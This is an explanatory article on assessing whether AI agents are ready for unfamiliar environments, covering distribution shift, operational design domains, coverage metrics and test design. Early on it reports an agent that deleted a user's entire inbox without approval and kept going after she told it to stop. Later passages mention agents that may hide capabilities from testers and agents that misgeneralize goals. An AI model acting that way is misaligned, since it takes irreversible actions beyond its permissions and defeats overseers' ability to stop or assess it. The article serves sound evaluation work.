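# Judging whether an AI agent is ready for an unfamiliar environment

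## What readiness for an unfamiliar environment means

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, each of which can change its surroundings. Developers train and test agents in one set of conditions and use them in another, where they do not always behave as well. Judging readiness means deciding, before release, whether there is enough evidence to let a particular agent act somewhere it has not yet worked. The problem comes up for robots, driverless cars and software that handles office mail.

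Suppose an office assistant built on a large language model has spent a month working in a sandbox, a copy of a company's systems with invented staff and mail, and has passed every test its developers set. On Monday it is due to get access to the live mailboxes, calendar and purchasing system. How well do those tests predict how it will behave in the live systems?

A small version of this case went wrong in public in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had run an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue's explanation, which Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, is that she had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered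 compaction and the instruction to wait was lost. Compaction condenses earlier text because the model can process only a limited amount at once. The agent kept going after she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to the computer. In a reply that appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she wrote that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

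### Agents, environments and what actions do

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a language-model agent as a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. Software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. "The agent" therefore means the model and harness together, including whatever compacts the model's context. Self-driving cars and chess engines run the same kind of loop.

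An agent's environment is everything it acts on and observes, including the rules that determine what its actions do. The source environment is where developers trained or tested the agent, and the target environment is where someone means to use it. For the office assistant, the sandbox is the source and the live company is the target.

The standard mathematical description of an agent at work is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states (the ways things can stand), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every state that might come next:

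p(s′ | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′, given that the agent takes action a in state s. The process is called "controlled" because the agent's actions influence it, and "Markov" because the probability depends only on the present state and action. The description of the state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

Office work fits this form surprisingly well. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) applied it to a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million recorded events. An action in the model is the next recorded activity, such as entering an invoice or lifting a payment block. The paper estimates p(s′ | s, a) as the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to s′ in the log. If the state is only the latest activity, the log has 42 states. If the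 state also includes the type of item, the invoice-checking rule, the value of the purchase and whether a person or a system was handling it, the log has 668.

Testers choose how finely to distinguish states, and that choice determines what they can notice. Someone who described Yue's two inboxes only by the job (look through the mail, propose deletions) would have recorded the same state twice and missed the difference that mattered, which was the size of the inboxes.

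The source and target are then two such processes, and the same agent can score differently in each. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as performance in the source minus performance in the target, on the same metric. A month of passed tests in the source doesn't establish how the agent will perform in the target.

### Three ways in which a target can differ

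A target that differs from the source is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), but researchers have not agreed on what the term covers for agents. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* notes this lack of consensus and adopts a narrow definition, in which a step from one state to the next is OOD if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. This definition covers only one of three things that can change.

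The target may include situations that never came up in the source. Yue's overfull inbox is one example. For the office assistant, it might be a message from a stranger posing as the finance director, if the sandbox had no such message.

An environment can also be unfamiliar because familiar situations occur in different proportions. Liu and colleagues report that a tool-using agent built on the model Qwen3-Next-80B made errors on 5.5% of requests in English and 46.5% in Chinese. In a typical error, the agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but copies a Chinese word into a field that accepts only English. If 5% of the sandbox requests were in Chinese and 60% of the live ones will be, the overall error rate rises from 0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 46.5, or about 7.6%, to 0.40 × 5.5 + 0.60 × 46.5, or about 30%, even though the agent has met both languages before and is no worse at any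 single request. A tester who kept separate counts for each language and knew the live mix could have predicted the 30%, but the overall sandbox score alone would not have been enough.

The remaining possibility is that the same action in the same state has a different effect, so that p(s′ | s, a) itself changes. In the sandbox, "send" drops a message into a dummy outbox; in the live company it reaches a supplier, who acts on it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a test around changes of this sort. They took command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, looked for an assumption on which the solution quietly relied, and broke it, leaving the instruction and the pass mark alone. A solution might write a file to a certain folder, for example, and the altered version makes that folder read-only. The researchers kept an altered task only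 if the old solution now failed and some other solution worked. On one set of tasks GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, succeeded 97.0% of the time before the change and 74.5% after it. All seven models in the test got worse on that set, by 15 to 49 percentage points. (Some of the alterations concerned what the agent could observe or was allowed to do, so the drop is not purely a matter of changed effects.)

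In practice, the three changes occur together. Once the folder is read-only, the agent starts to get error messages it has rarely or never seen, so the changed effect also produces new situations and new frequencies. A tester who reads the agent's records afterwards may see that something has changed but not be able to tell what.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by cause. It identifies five things that can change in reinforcement learning, or training by reward: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen action reaches the environment, what the action does, and what earns a reward. The ranking of learning methods varied with which of these changed, both in published benchmarks and in the paper's own small grid-world experiments. The experiments are simple,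 but it is hard to fault the conclusion that doing well under one shift does not establish robustness under another. A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it specifies the shift.

They also distinguish differences between training and use from changes that happen during use. A live office has both, since it differs from the sandbox on the agent's first day and someone will update the purchasing software in the spring.

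### Readiness as a relation

An agent is ready for an environment when evidence supports the claim that, under specified safeguards, it keeps harm and failure there below a stated level. Saying "the assistant is ready" without specifying the environment, safeguards and level is incomplete, like saying a bridge is strong enough without specifying the load.

A readiness claim applies to one version of the agent, including its model and harness. If developers swap the model or change how the harness condenses old text, they have a different agent, and their old evidence may no longer apply. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for qualifying agents for business workflows, ties each claim to the configuration that produced the evidence. The target environment also needs a description, which makers of driverless cars call an operational design domain: a list of the conditions in which the system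 is supposed to work.

Safeguards can matter as much as the agent does. Yue's only safeguard was a sentence in the agent's working text, and the new environment caused it to drop out of that text. If the mail account had blocked every deletion until she clicked a button, the same agent could not have emptied the inbox. What the operators tell the agent beforehand also matters. When Singh and colleagues told the models in the instruction what had changed, without advice on how to handle it, the models recovered on average 72% of the performance they had lost.

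People are most often vague about how much failure they will tolerate. An office may accept one clumsy draft in twenty but not one emptied mailbox in a thousand. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the catastrophic actions of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. It also matters whether the tolerated failure rate applies to each step or to the whole job. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, on agents that get 95% of their steps right but become chaotic over twenty steps. If the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of getting all twenty steps right is about 36% (0.95²⁰).

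A claim that an agent is ready also needs evidence. An agent that would do no harm is still not ready until someone can show that it would do none. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a scoring scheme in which missing evidence blocks release. Bousetouane's company has an interest in agent evaluation, and his notion of readiness is broader, including legal compliance and who owns and monitors the agent. The central distinction between capability and readiness does not depend on his scheme, since a capable agent can still be unready and documentation cannot make an incapable one ready.

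### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Readiness is easy to confuse with capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also separates the two, listing capabilities such as offensive hacking and propensities such as lawlessness or discriminatory bias as different sources of risk, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

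Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that can find the best allocation of staff to tasks but regularly fails to because it favours one sex or age group. They also point out that more capability never hurts, while too much or too little of a propensity can. For example, an agent might be offered a sure $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious agent would wrongly take the sure money and a reckless one would wrongly chase the $500, so an agent does well only if its appetite for risk falls within a certain band.

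That band depends on the task, so behaviour that was acceptable in one environment can become unacceptable in another after release, even if the agent's tendencies stay the same. For example, a habit of acting without asking may be harmless in a sandbox that can be fully reset, but cause serious harm in a live mailbox. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone, so an evaluator has reason to measure both. However, neither measurement includes the safeguards or the tolerated level of failure.

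Yue's agent fits neither heading well. It was able to refrain from deleting mail, and did so for weeks. The failure came from the combination of that agent, that inbox and a safeguard that could disappear.

### Three measures and a dispute

Most of the evidence for a readiness claim comes from coverage, competence and calibration. Coverage is the share of relevant situations that training or testing has included, and it depends on what one counts. In the purchasing log, Pal and Bhattacharya found that situations with fewer than a thousand past examples made up 4.6% of recorded activity, while combinations of a situation and a next action below the same threshold made up 12.5%.

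Competence is how often, and how consistently, the agent does the task correctly and within its limits. It answers how well the agent performs where someone has looked. Consistency is part of it because, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. (The word has another use in the literature: *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reserves "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for showing it.)

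Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration determines whether the agent's confidence can be used as a signal to stop or ask for help. Yue's weeks with the test inbox were fair evidence of the agent's competence, but only within the range tested, which did not include an inbox of realistic size.

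Researchers disagree about whether such measurements can certify an agent in general or only for a target that someone has described. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are among those who want to replace benchmark scores with measures of capability that do not depend on the mix of tasks, which would give each agent a profile that applies across environments. *READY or Not* disclaims universal certification and limits a claim to the kind of workflows that the evaluation represented. A stronger view is that no score is a property of the agent alone. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask the safety version of the question, which is whether testers who know that an agent behaves safely in one setting can count on it to do so in a similar one. Judging similarity is difficult because someone has to say which features of the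 two settings must match and find out before release whether they do.

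## Describe the target environment and state the claim

Evaluators have to describe the environment where the agent will work before they measure anything. Without a description, they can't tell which situations to test. If they write it after the tests, they can define the environment to include only the situations the agent passed. Engineers of driverless cars have done this the longest, and most proposals for software agents borrow from them.

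### The designed domain and the conditions on the road

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. An ODD covers conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the kind of road. Waymo, for example, defines an ODD for its driverless taxis.

A car may well meet conditions outside its ODD. BSI (2023), the British standards body, therefore has a separate term, "target operational domain", for the real-world conditions that a system may meet in deployment. The CCAM taxonomy, an online glossary of automated driving, calls the conditions around the vehicle right now its "current operational domain" (*Current operational domain*). But its entry for *Operational design domain* (2025) lists both terms as synonyms for ODD. An evaluator has to keep the three apart, because the release decision depends on how much of the target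 operational domain lies outside the ODD and whether the system detects when it has left the ODD.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that the SAE definition never explains what an "operating condition" is, and offers a mathematical version. Someone chooses a list of attributes, A₁ to Aₙ, each with a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is every combination of those values:

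OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the part of this set in which the engineers designed the system to operate safely. It may contain infinitely many combinations, but a short list of statements can pick it out. Shakeri's example has three:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrians present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its ODD at a given time and place only if all three conditions are true there. The wording allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires less than 60, so even this simple example leaves unclear whether a car doing exactly 60 is inside its ODD.

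An ODD can also include rules about what is allowed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can steer through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. Once the robot leaves its ODD, every guarantee that depends on the ODD no longer holds, however capable the robot is.

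### A domain for AI systems in general

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed ODDs for AI systems of every kind. Khlaaf objected that auditors mostly examined a model's general properties without asking where people would use it. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risk of them all. She pointed to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. On this view, evaluators can assess a model for one task without first working out how to test it for every conceivable task.

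Her ODD has five categories:

- the field of application
- the people involved, from users to those who label the data
- the "vector", or the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, language and disability
- assets, such as data, money and staff

Assessors go through all five, including those that seem harmless, and look for hazards that arise when they combine. One of her sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. When someone uses it on non-white skin, it is more likely to miss a cancer.

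The scheme covers who might be harmed in more detail than what the system can do. That suits a classifier, which only returns a label, but an agent can take actions, so its description also needs to list them.

### What to write down for a software agent

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons and several universities and companies, describe a deployed agent D by five items:

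S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is how much the agent does on its own, O is the ODD, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives a similar list and counts a run as within bounds only if every step is. Nobody has yet shown that the draft passes the first test Hsu and colleagues set for it, which is that two banks using it would describe the same agent in the same words.

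The list of tools and permissions should come from the agent's actual account. An agent may be limited to read-only access by policy even though its account can also write. Hsu and colleagues want the description to record such conflicts. They rank actions in twelve classes, mainly by how hard the actions are to undo. Drafting a message for a person is fully reversible, sending one to a customer is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. Changing access rights and creating more agents rank last because they can expand what the agent can do.

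This ranking identifies the actions that nobody can undo, but not the steps that many tasks depend on. In a purchasing office, looking up a supplier's record changes nothing, but if the agent picks the wrong record, every later step of the order goes wrong too. Both kinds of step are critical and belong in the description.

The description needs to give the proportions of different kinds of data and users as well as the permitted values, because the overall error rate depends on the mix, as the earlier example of English and Chinese requests showed. It also needs to include the other agents that this one will interact with, because several agents together can do what none of them can do alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction from it and a third submits it.

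Human review is easy to overstate. Khlaaf's list of roles for the "human in the loop" includes "warm body". Hsu and colleagues accept the claim that a person approves every important action only if the approval log shows reviewers taking their time, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If reviewers click through everything, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as working by itself, whatever its settings. They suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, so heavier use requires more reviewers.

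### A page for the office assistant

Here is such a description for the office assistant, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Version 1.4, including model, harness and compaction settings |
| Tasks | Sort mail, draft replies, book meetings, prepare purchase orders |
| Tools and permissions | Reads and files mail, writes drafts, books internal meetings. Outside mail and orders wait for a reviewer's click. No right to delete mail, make payments or change permissions |
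| Data | Mailboxes of up to 50,000 messages; 40% of requests in English, 60% in Chinese |
| Users | 60 members of staff, who receive mail from anyone |
| Other agents | Ordering agents at 12 named suppliers |
| Irreversible actions | Sending outside mail, submitting orders |
| Critical steps | The irreversible actions, plus finding the right supplier record and reading the spending limit |
| Human review | Two reviewers, who handle at most 60 approvals a day between them |
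| Scale of use | About 200 tasks a day, of which 40 need approval |
| Out of scope | Payroll, legal and personnel mail; larger mailboxes; other languages; orders from other suppliers |

The claim then reads:

> In these conditions, version 1.4 makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 4,000 tasks, at 95% confidence, provided the mail and purchasing systems hold back everything that a reviewer has not approved. A serious error is an outside message or order that goes out with the wrong content, amount or recipient, or mail that staff cannot find within a day. The assistant leaves any request outside the description untouched and passes it to the duty clerk. The claim lapses after one month, or as soon as anyone changes the model, harness, tools, permissions or approval rules.

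The failure level comes from the scale of use. At 200 tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a serious error every working week, while 1 in 4,000 means about one a month. The confidence level concerns the tests: an assistant whose true rate was 1 in 4,000 or worse would pass them at most one time in twenty. (That takes roughly 12,000 independent test tasks without a serious error.)

The one-month limit and the list of changes that end the claim follow two worked examples by Hsu and colleagues, one for a coding agent and one for an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime. However, their examples don't specify a failure rate. The coding agent must make "no attempted catastrophic action during the run", but the length of the run isn't given, so a hundred tasks without such an attempt would meet this condition as well as a hundred thousand.

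An evaluator can disprove the claim about the assistant without waiting for an accident. The claim is false if the assistant's account can delete mail, reviewers approve planted mistakes, or the assistant starts work on a payroll request.

### How descriptions go wrong

The most troublesome mistake is to leave out an attribute because nobody thought of it. The size of Summer Yue's inbox is one example. Tuan and Sanyal report another from a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers in shadow mode, running alongside the normal process without making decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a name-conversion rule had stripped the diacritics from Vietnamese names.

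Such a gap is hard to catch because a monitor that checks only the listed attributes will report no problem. Shakeri notes that the choice of attributes depends on how much detail someone judged relevant. For example, only some road standards include the type of asphalt.

A checklist helps somewhat. Khlaaf's includes language, which might have led someone to ask about Vietnamese names, but nothing in it would prompt a question about inbox size. Another precaution is to cap every measurable quantity at the largest value tested, as the assistant's page does for mailboxes. This would have kept Yue's agent out of her real inbox, but only if someone had thought to measure inbox size.

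Tuan and Sanyal also tested whether a more formal description leads to better tests. Scenarios that language models wrote from a structured account of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. The advantage over simply prompting the model was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They withheld 30% of the account from the models, so the full account would probably give higher coverage, but 48.3% is still far from complete.

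A description can also list the right attribute but divide it into categories that are too coarse. "Outside mail" covers both a note confirming a meeting and a note accepting a supplier's price. If the assistant is reliable at confirming meetings but poor at accepting prices, readers can't see the danger from a single error rate for outside mail. Hsu and colleagues use narrower categories in their financial-crime example, which covers two patterns of suspicious transactions and excludes trade-based laundering and terrorist financing, among others.

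Finer categories quickly multiply the number of combinations. Ten attributes with four values each already give about a million. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, and argues that complex domains need something more general than the tree-shaped breakdowns car makers commonly use. No level of detail is right in general, but a sensible rule is to split a category when there is reason to think that the agent's error rate, or the harm from an error, differs within it.

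### When the other parties are unknown

Some settings are hard to describe because the deployer cannot know who the agent will deal with. Reid and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent built for human callers may increasingly deal with customers' own agents, which need not identify themselves. A company can test against plausible counterparties it invents, but the results then depend on its guesses. The results can also go out of date. For example, a booking agent that passed its tests among a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later.

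Reid and colleagues conclude that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will face, the more it has to test what the agent can do instead of what it tends to do. Tendencies appear under particular conditions, and a company that runs every agent in a system can measure them by recreating those conditions. On the open internet, the possible counterparties are unlimited and keep changing, so a tendency measured in one setting may not appear in another.

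The argument seems right, but capability tests are a weak substitute. Reid and colleagues themselves note that one example proves an agent has a capability, but no number of tests proves that it lacks one if it has a reason to hide it. Capability tests also don't give a failure rate. A cautious deployer therefore has to assume that the agent may do anything its permissions allow, and limit them accordingly.

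Hsu and colleagues take this approach to platforms on which bank staff build their own agents, where the range of uses is deliberately left open. The claim for such a platform is that software makes certain actions unavailable and that no session can reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample refutes it. The claim covers only the limits on what agents can do, not whether any agent on the platform does its work well.

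The company could make both kinds of claim about the office assistant. For the twelve named suppliers, it knows enough to state an error rate and test it. For mail from strangers, it could let the assistant read and draft but have a person write and send anything that commits the company. It would then claim only that the assistant has no means of making such commitments itself.

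## Measure coverage

An evaluator who has a written description of the target environment can work out how much of it the agent has already encountered. Deciding what to count is harder than doing the arithmetic, because the same set of tests can have 100% coverage by one count and 2% by another.

### From counting tests to counting combinations

The simplest measure is the number of test scenarios. This number is not very informative by itself, since the 12,000 tests behind the office assistant's claim could all be requests to book a meeting. The share of a fixed list that the tests cover is more informative. For example, *AgentAssay* (2026) divides the number of tools the tests call by the number the agent has, so tests that call three of ten tools score 30%. The paper acknowledges that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as varied use.

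Software engineers often measure coverage by branches, the points where a program can go one way or another. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured it in agent harnesses, for the branches that depend on the model's output. The part that handles tool actions had the best tests, but they tried every outcome at only 38% of branches and at least one outcome at 61%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for how much coverage is enough for agents, and developers decide project by project.

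Branch coverage measures how much of the agent's own software the tests exercise, but an evaluator also needs to know how much of the environment they reach. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a measure called combinatorial coverage. It is based on studies that found that one or two conditions trigger most software failures, and that failures needing three or more are progressively rarer. A tester should therefore check whether every pair of values has occurred together in at least one test.

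Their example has four settings, each either 0 or 1, and four tests:

| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Settings a and b take the values 00, 01 and 10 together but never 11, so the tests cover three of their four combinations. There are six ways to choose two settings and four combinations for each choice, which makes 24 pairs of values. The tests cover 19 of them, or 79%. The general formula, for combinations of t values at a time, is

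coverage = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of combinations in the tests and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones.

Large test sets can score poorly on this measure. Engineers wrote nearly 7,500 tests for one NASA spacecraft and still missed some pairs. At the train maker Bombardier, tests engineers wrote by hand covered on average 78.6% of pairs, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations.

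### One set of tests, two targets

A target rarely contains every valid combination, so a general score may count gaps that will never matter there. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two data sets directly. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) writes the measure as

difference = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

Here Sₜ and Tₜ are the combinations in the source and the target, and Tₜ \ Sₜ contains those found only in the target. One minus the difference is the overlap, the share of the target's combinations that the source includes. The source can be the training data or the tests. Overlap with the training data suggests how much of the target the agent has had a chance to learn, while overlap with the tests shows how much of it someone has tested.

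Suppose the office assistant's developers describe each request by five attributes with four values each: the task, the sender, the language, the size of the mailbox and the type of attachment. There are ten ways to choose two attributes, and each choice has 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 pairs of values in total. The company is considering two offices for the assistant.

| | Pairs of values | Pairs the tests cover | Coverage |
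|---|---|---|---|
| Everything possible | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| Target A, the head office | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Target B, a new branch | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The assistant and its tests are the same in every row. Someone who knew only the 75% figure would worry too much about the head office and too little about the branch.

Each test contains ten pairs, and a standard construction called an orthogonal array covers all 160 pairs in just 16 tests. However, these tests would cover only a quarter of the three-way combinations and under 2% of the 1,024 complete situations. "Full coverage" therefore means little unless the tester specifies what is covered.

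The 95% for the head office can also mislead, because each pair counts once, however often it occurs. One of the four missing pairs might be a purchase order with a scanned attachment. If 30% of live requests contain that pair, at least 30% of the work involves a pair the tests don't cover.

The difference in coverage between two data sets depends on which one is the source. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* describes models that detect aeroplanes in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California lost accuracy on Northern California, while one trained on only 10,849 images of Northern California lost none on Southern California. The researchers divided each of 12 image features into three ranges. Of the pairs of feature ranges that appeared in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images.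 This fits the accuracy results, but it is one case, and the researchers were trying to explain a result they already knew.

### Two agents that look the same until the reward moves

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, tests more directly whether gaps in training lead to failure. In one experiment, two agents each had to reach a reward in a square room on a grid. One agent was trained with the reward placed anywhere in the room, and the other with the reward always in the southern quadrant. When the reward is in the south, both agents collect it almost every time, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them there.

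The researchers then moved the reward to other parts of the room before letting the agents go. They ran 1,000 trials per agent and estimated how often each one reached it:

| Reward placed in | Agent trained on the whole room | Agent trained on the south |
|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

A target with rewards spread evenly over the room would lower the second agent's success rate to about 61%. That average would also hide the fact that the agent usually fails in the north. Déletang and colleagues recommend dividing the range of environments into parts, estimating success in each, and subdividing any part where the results look odd.

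The gap in training correctly predicted that the second agent would have trouble outside the south, but not how much. The agent had never had a reward in the west during training, yet it reached the reward there 71% of the time. Déletang and colleagues note that success falls with distance from the south, which fits the result in the north but doesn't obviously explain why the agent did so much better in the west than in the east. A tester can use coverage to decide where to look for failures, but needs trials to measure the success rate.

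The same thing happens with much larger models. LIBERO is a popular simulated test for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts. Models that had scored above 90% did far worse when the researchers moved the objects farther. On one set of tasks, π0.5, the strongest of the three models they tested, succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never succeeded. When the researchers removed the bottle that a model was supposed to pick up, the arm still went to the usual place and closed its gripper on nothing.

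In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained their own model on 132,610 generated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects in new positions. They compared it with a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO's original layouts. Each reported result comes from 200 trials.

| Layout | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 96.5% |
| Objects swapped | 19.5% | 96.5% |
| Target object moved 28 cm along one axis | 10.5% | 86.5% |

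Anyone choosing by the original test would have picked π0.5, which did far worse than RageVLA on these tasks once the objects moved. On another set of LIBERO tasks, the two did about equally well after a swap (38% for π0.5 and 36% for RageVLA). The comparison doesn't isolate training coverage, because RageVLA, unlike π0.5, also receives an explicit list of object positions. Varied layouts also have limits, since a 28 cm move along the other axis cut RageVLA's success to 49.5%.

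Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA without varying the objects' colours or textures. On one set of tasks with altered objects, it scored 45%, against a published 92% for π0.5. One would expect RageVLA to be weak there, but π0.5 had no such variation in LIBERO's demonstrations either. Its much broader earlier training probably helped, and a coverage figure for the LIBERO data alone would not have reflected that.

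### What a coverage score leaves out

An attribute that nobody listed cannot lower the score, so the score can be misleading. In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, an agent had to fetch a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. During training, the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right, and the agent found the pill about 99% of the time. When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, the agent went to the correct end only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor.

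A tester who listed only the position of the pill would have recorded both positions and reported 100% coverage. Adding the floor to the list lowers coverage to two of the four combinations, or 50%. The measure works well once someone suspects that the floor matters, but it doesn't help them discover that.

Counting every situation equally also ignores how much harm each could cause. In a driving test, a child running into the road counts the same as a dry junction at noon. A tester can correct for this by weighting each situation by its potential harm, but then has to justify the weights.

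Coverage also doesn't show whether the agent passed its tests. The head office's coverage would still be 95% if the assistant had failed every one. Kuhn and colleagues similarly point out that a test of an ordinary program can run a faulty line without revealing the fault.

An agent can meet a situation repeatedly in training and still learn nothing from it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, and the score for each maze runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce that mouse, even though the training data included mazes with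 the cheese elsewhere. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, but in its grid-world experiments, training on randomly drawn mazes did produce agents of this kind. Methods that seek out the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better, though not perfectly.

### Whether new discoveries reveal what remains

There is a good reply to the worry about unseen situations, which is that the rate at which new ones turn up indicates how many are left. Ecologists face the same problem with undiscovered species, and statisticians have a simple estimate for it, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

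probability that the next situation is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once. The formula works because an observation removed at random from the sample would be new to the rest only if it was the only one of its kind, and the chance of that is f₁ / n.

If a sample of 2,000 office requests contains 60 kinds that occur only once, about 3% of future requests should be of a kind not in the sample, or about six a day at 200 requests a day. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes this estimate for machine learning in general, extends it to situations with too few examples as well as none, and includes a version weighted by harm.

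The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from the target environment. Requests that developers invented for a sandbox don't meet this assumption, and 2,000 of them would show only how much of what those developers might invent hasn't appeared yet. Real traffic from the target environment, which a company can record and replay, comes much closer to meeting it, at least until the work changes.

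Measured coverage also depends on how finely the evaluator divides situations. Pal and colleagues sorted data from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities. They then split the activities by the tilt of the sensor, which gave 44 states, and by the intensity of the movement, which gave 78. Each split increased the share of the data in states with few examples. In a second set of sensor data, divided even more finely, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples.

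They got the same 95% from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the match as evidence of a general pattern. The evidence is weak, because 275 admissions spread over many codes will nearly always leave most codes with few examples, and coarser codes would have given a lower figure. Their curves also treat each state's share of the data as its true probability instead of using the Good-Turing estimate, so a state that never occurred gets a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how sparse the existing data is, not how much is missing from it.

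Some testers generate new cases until they stop finding new dangers. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for dangers that three safety benchmarks had missed. They turned each benchmark into a short set of safety rules, added the rules to an agent's instructions, and measured the share of newly generated cases that still led it to act unsafely. As they added cases, this share rose and then levelled off at a value that depended on the environment.

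The benchmarks reportedly miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns, but that share depends partly on the agent. In the five environments where GPT-5 was tested, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for the weaker Qwen3-32B. Because a model made up the cases, these percentages don't measure how often the dangers would arise in use.

A coverage curve that levels off is also poor evidence that little remains to be found. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared equal numbers of random tests and tests written by a coding agent for programming problems. Coverage from the random tests rose quickly and then flattened, while the agent's tests kept adding coverage.

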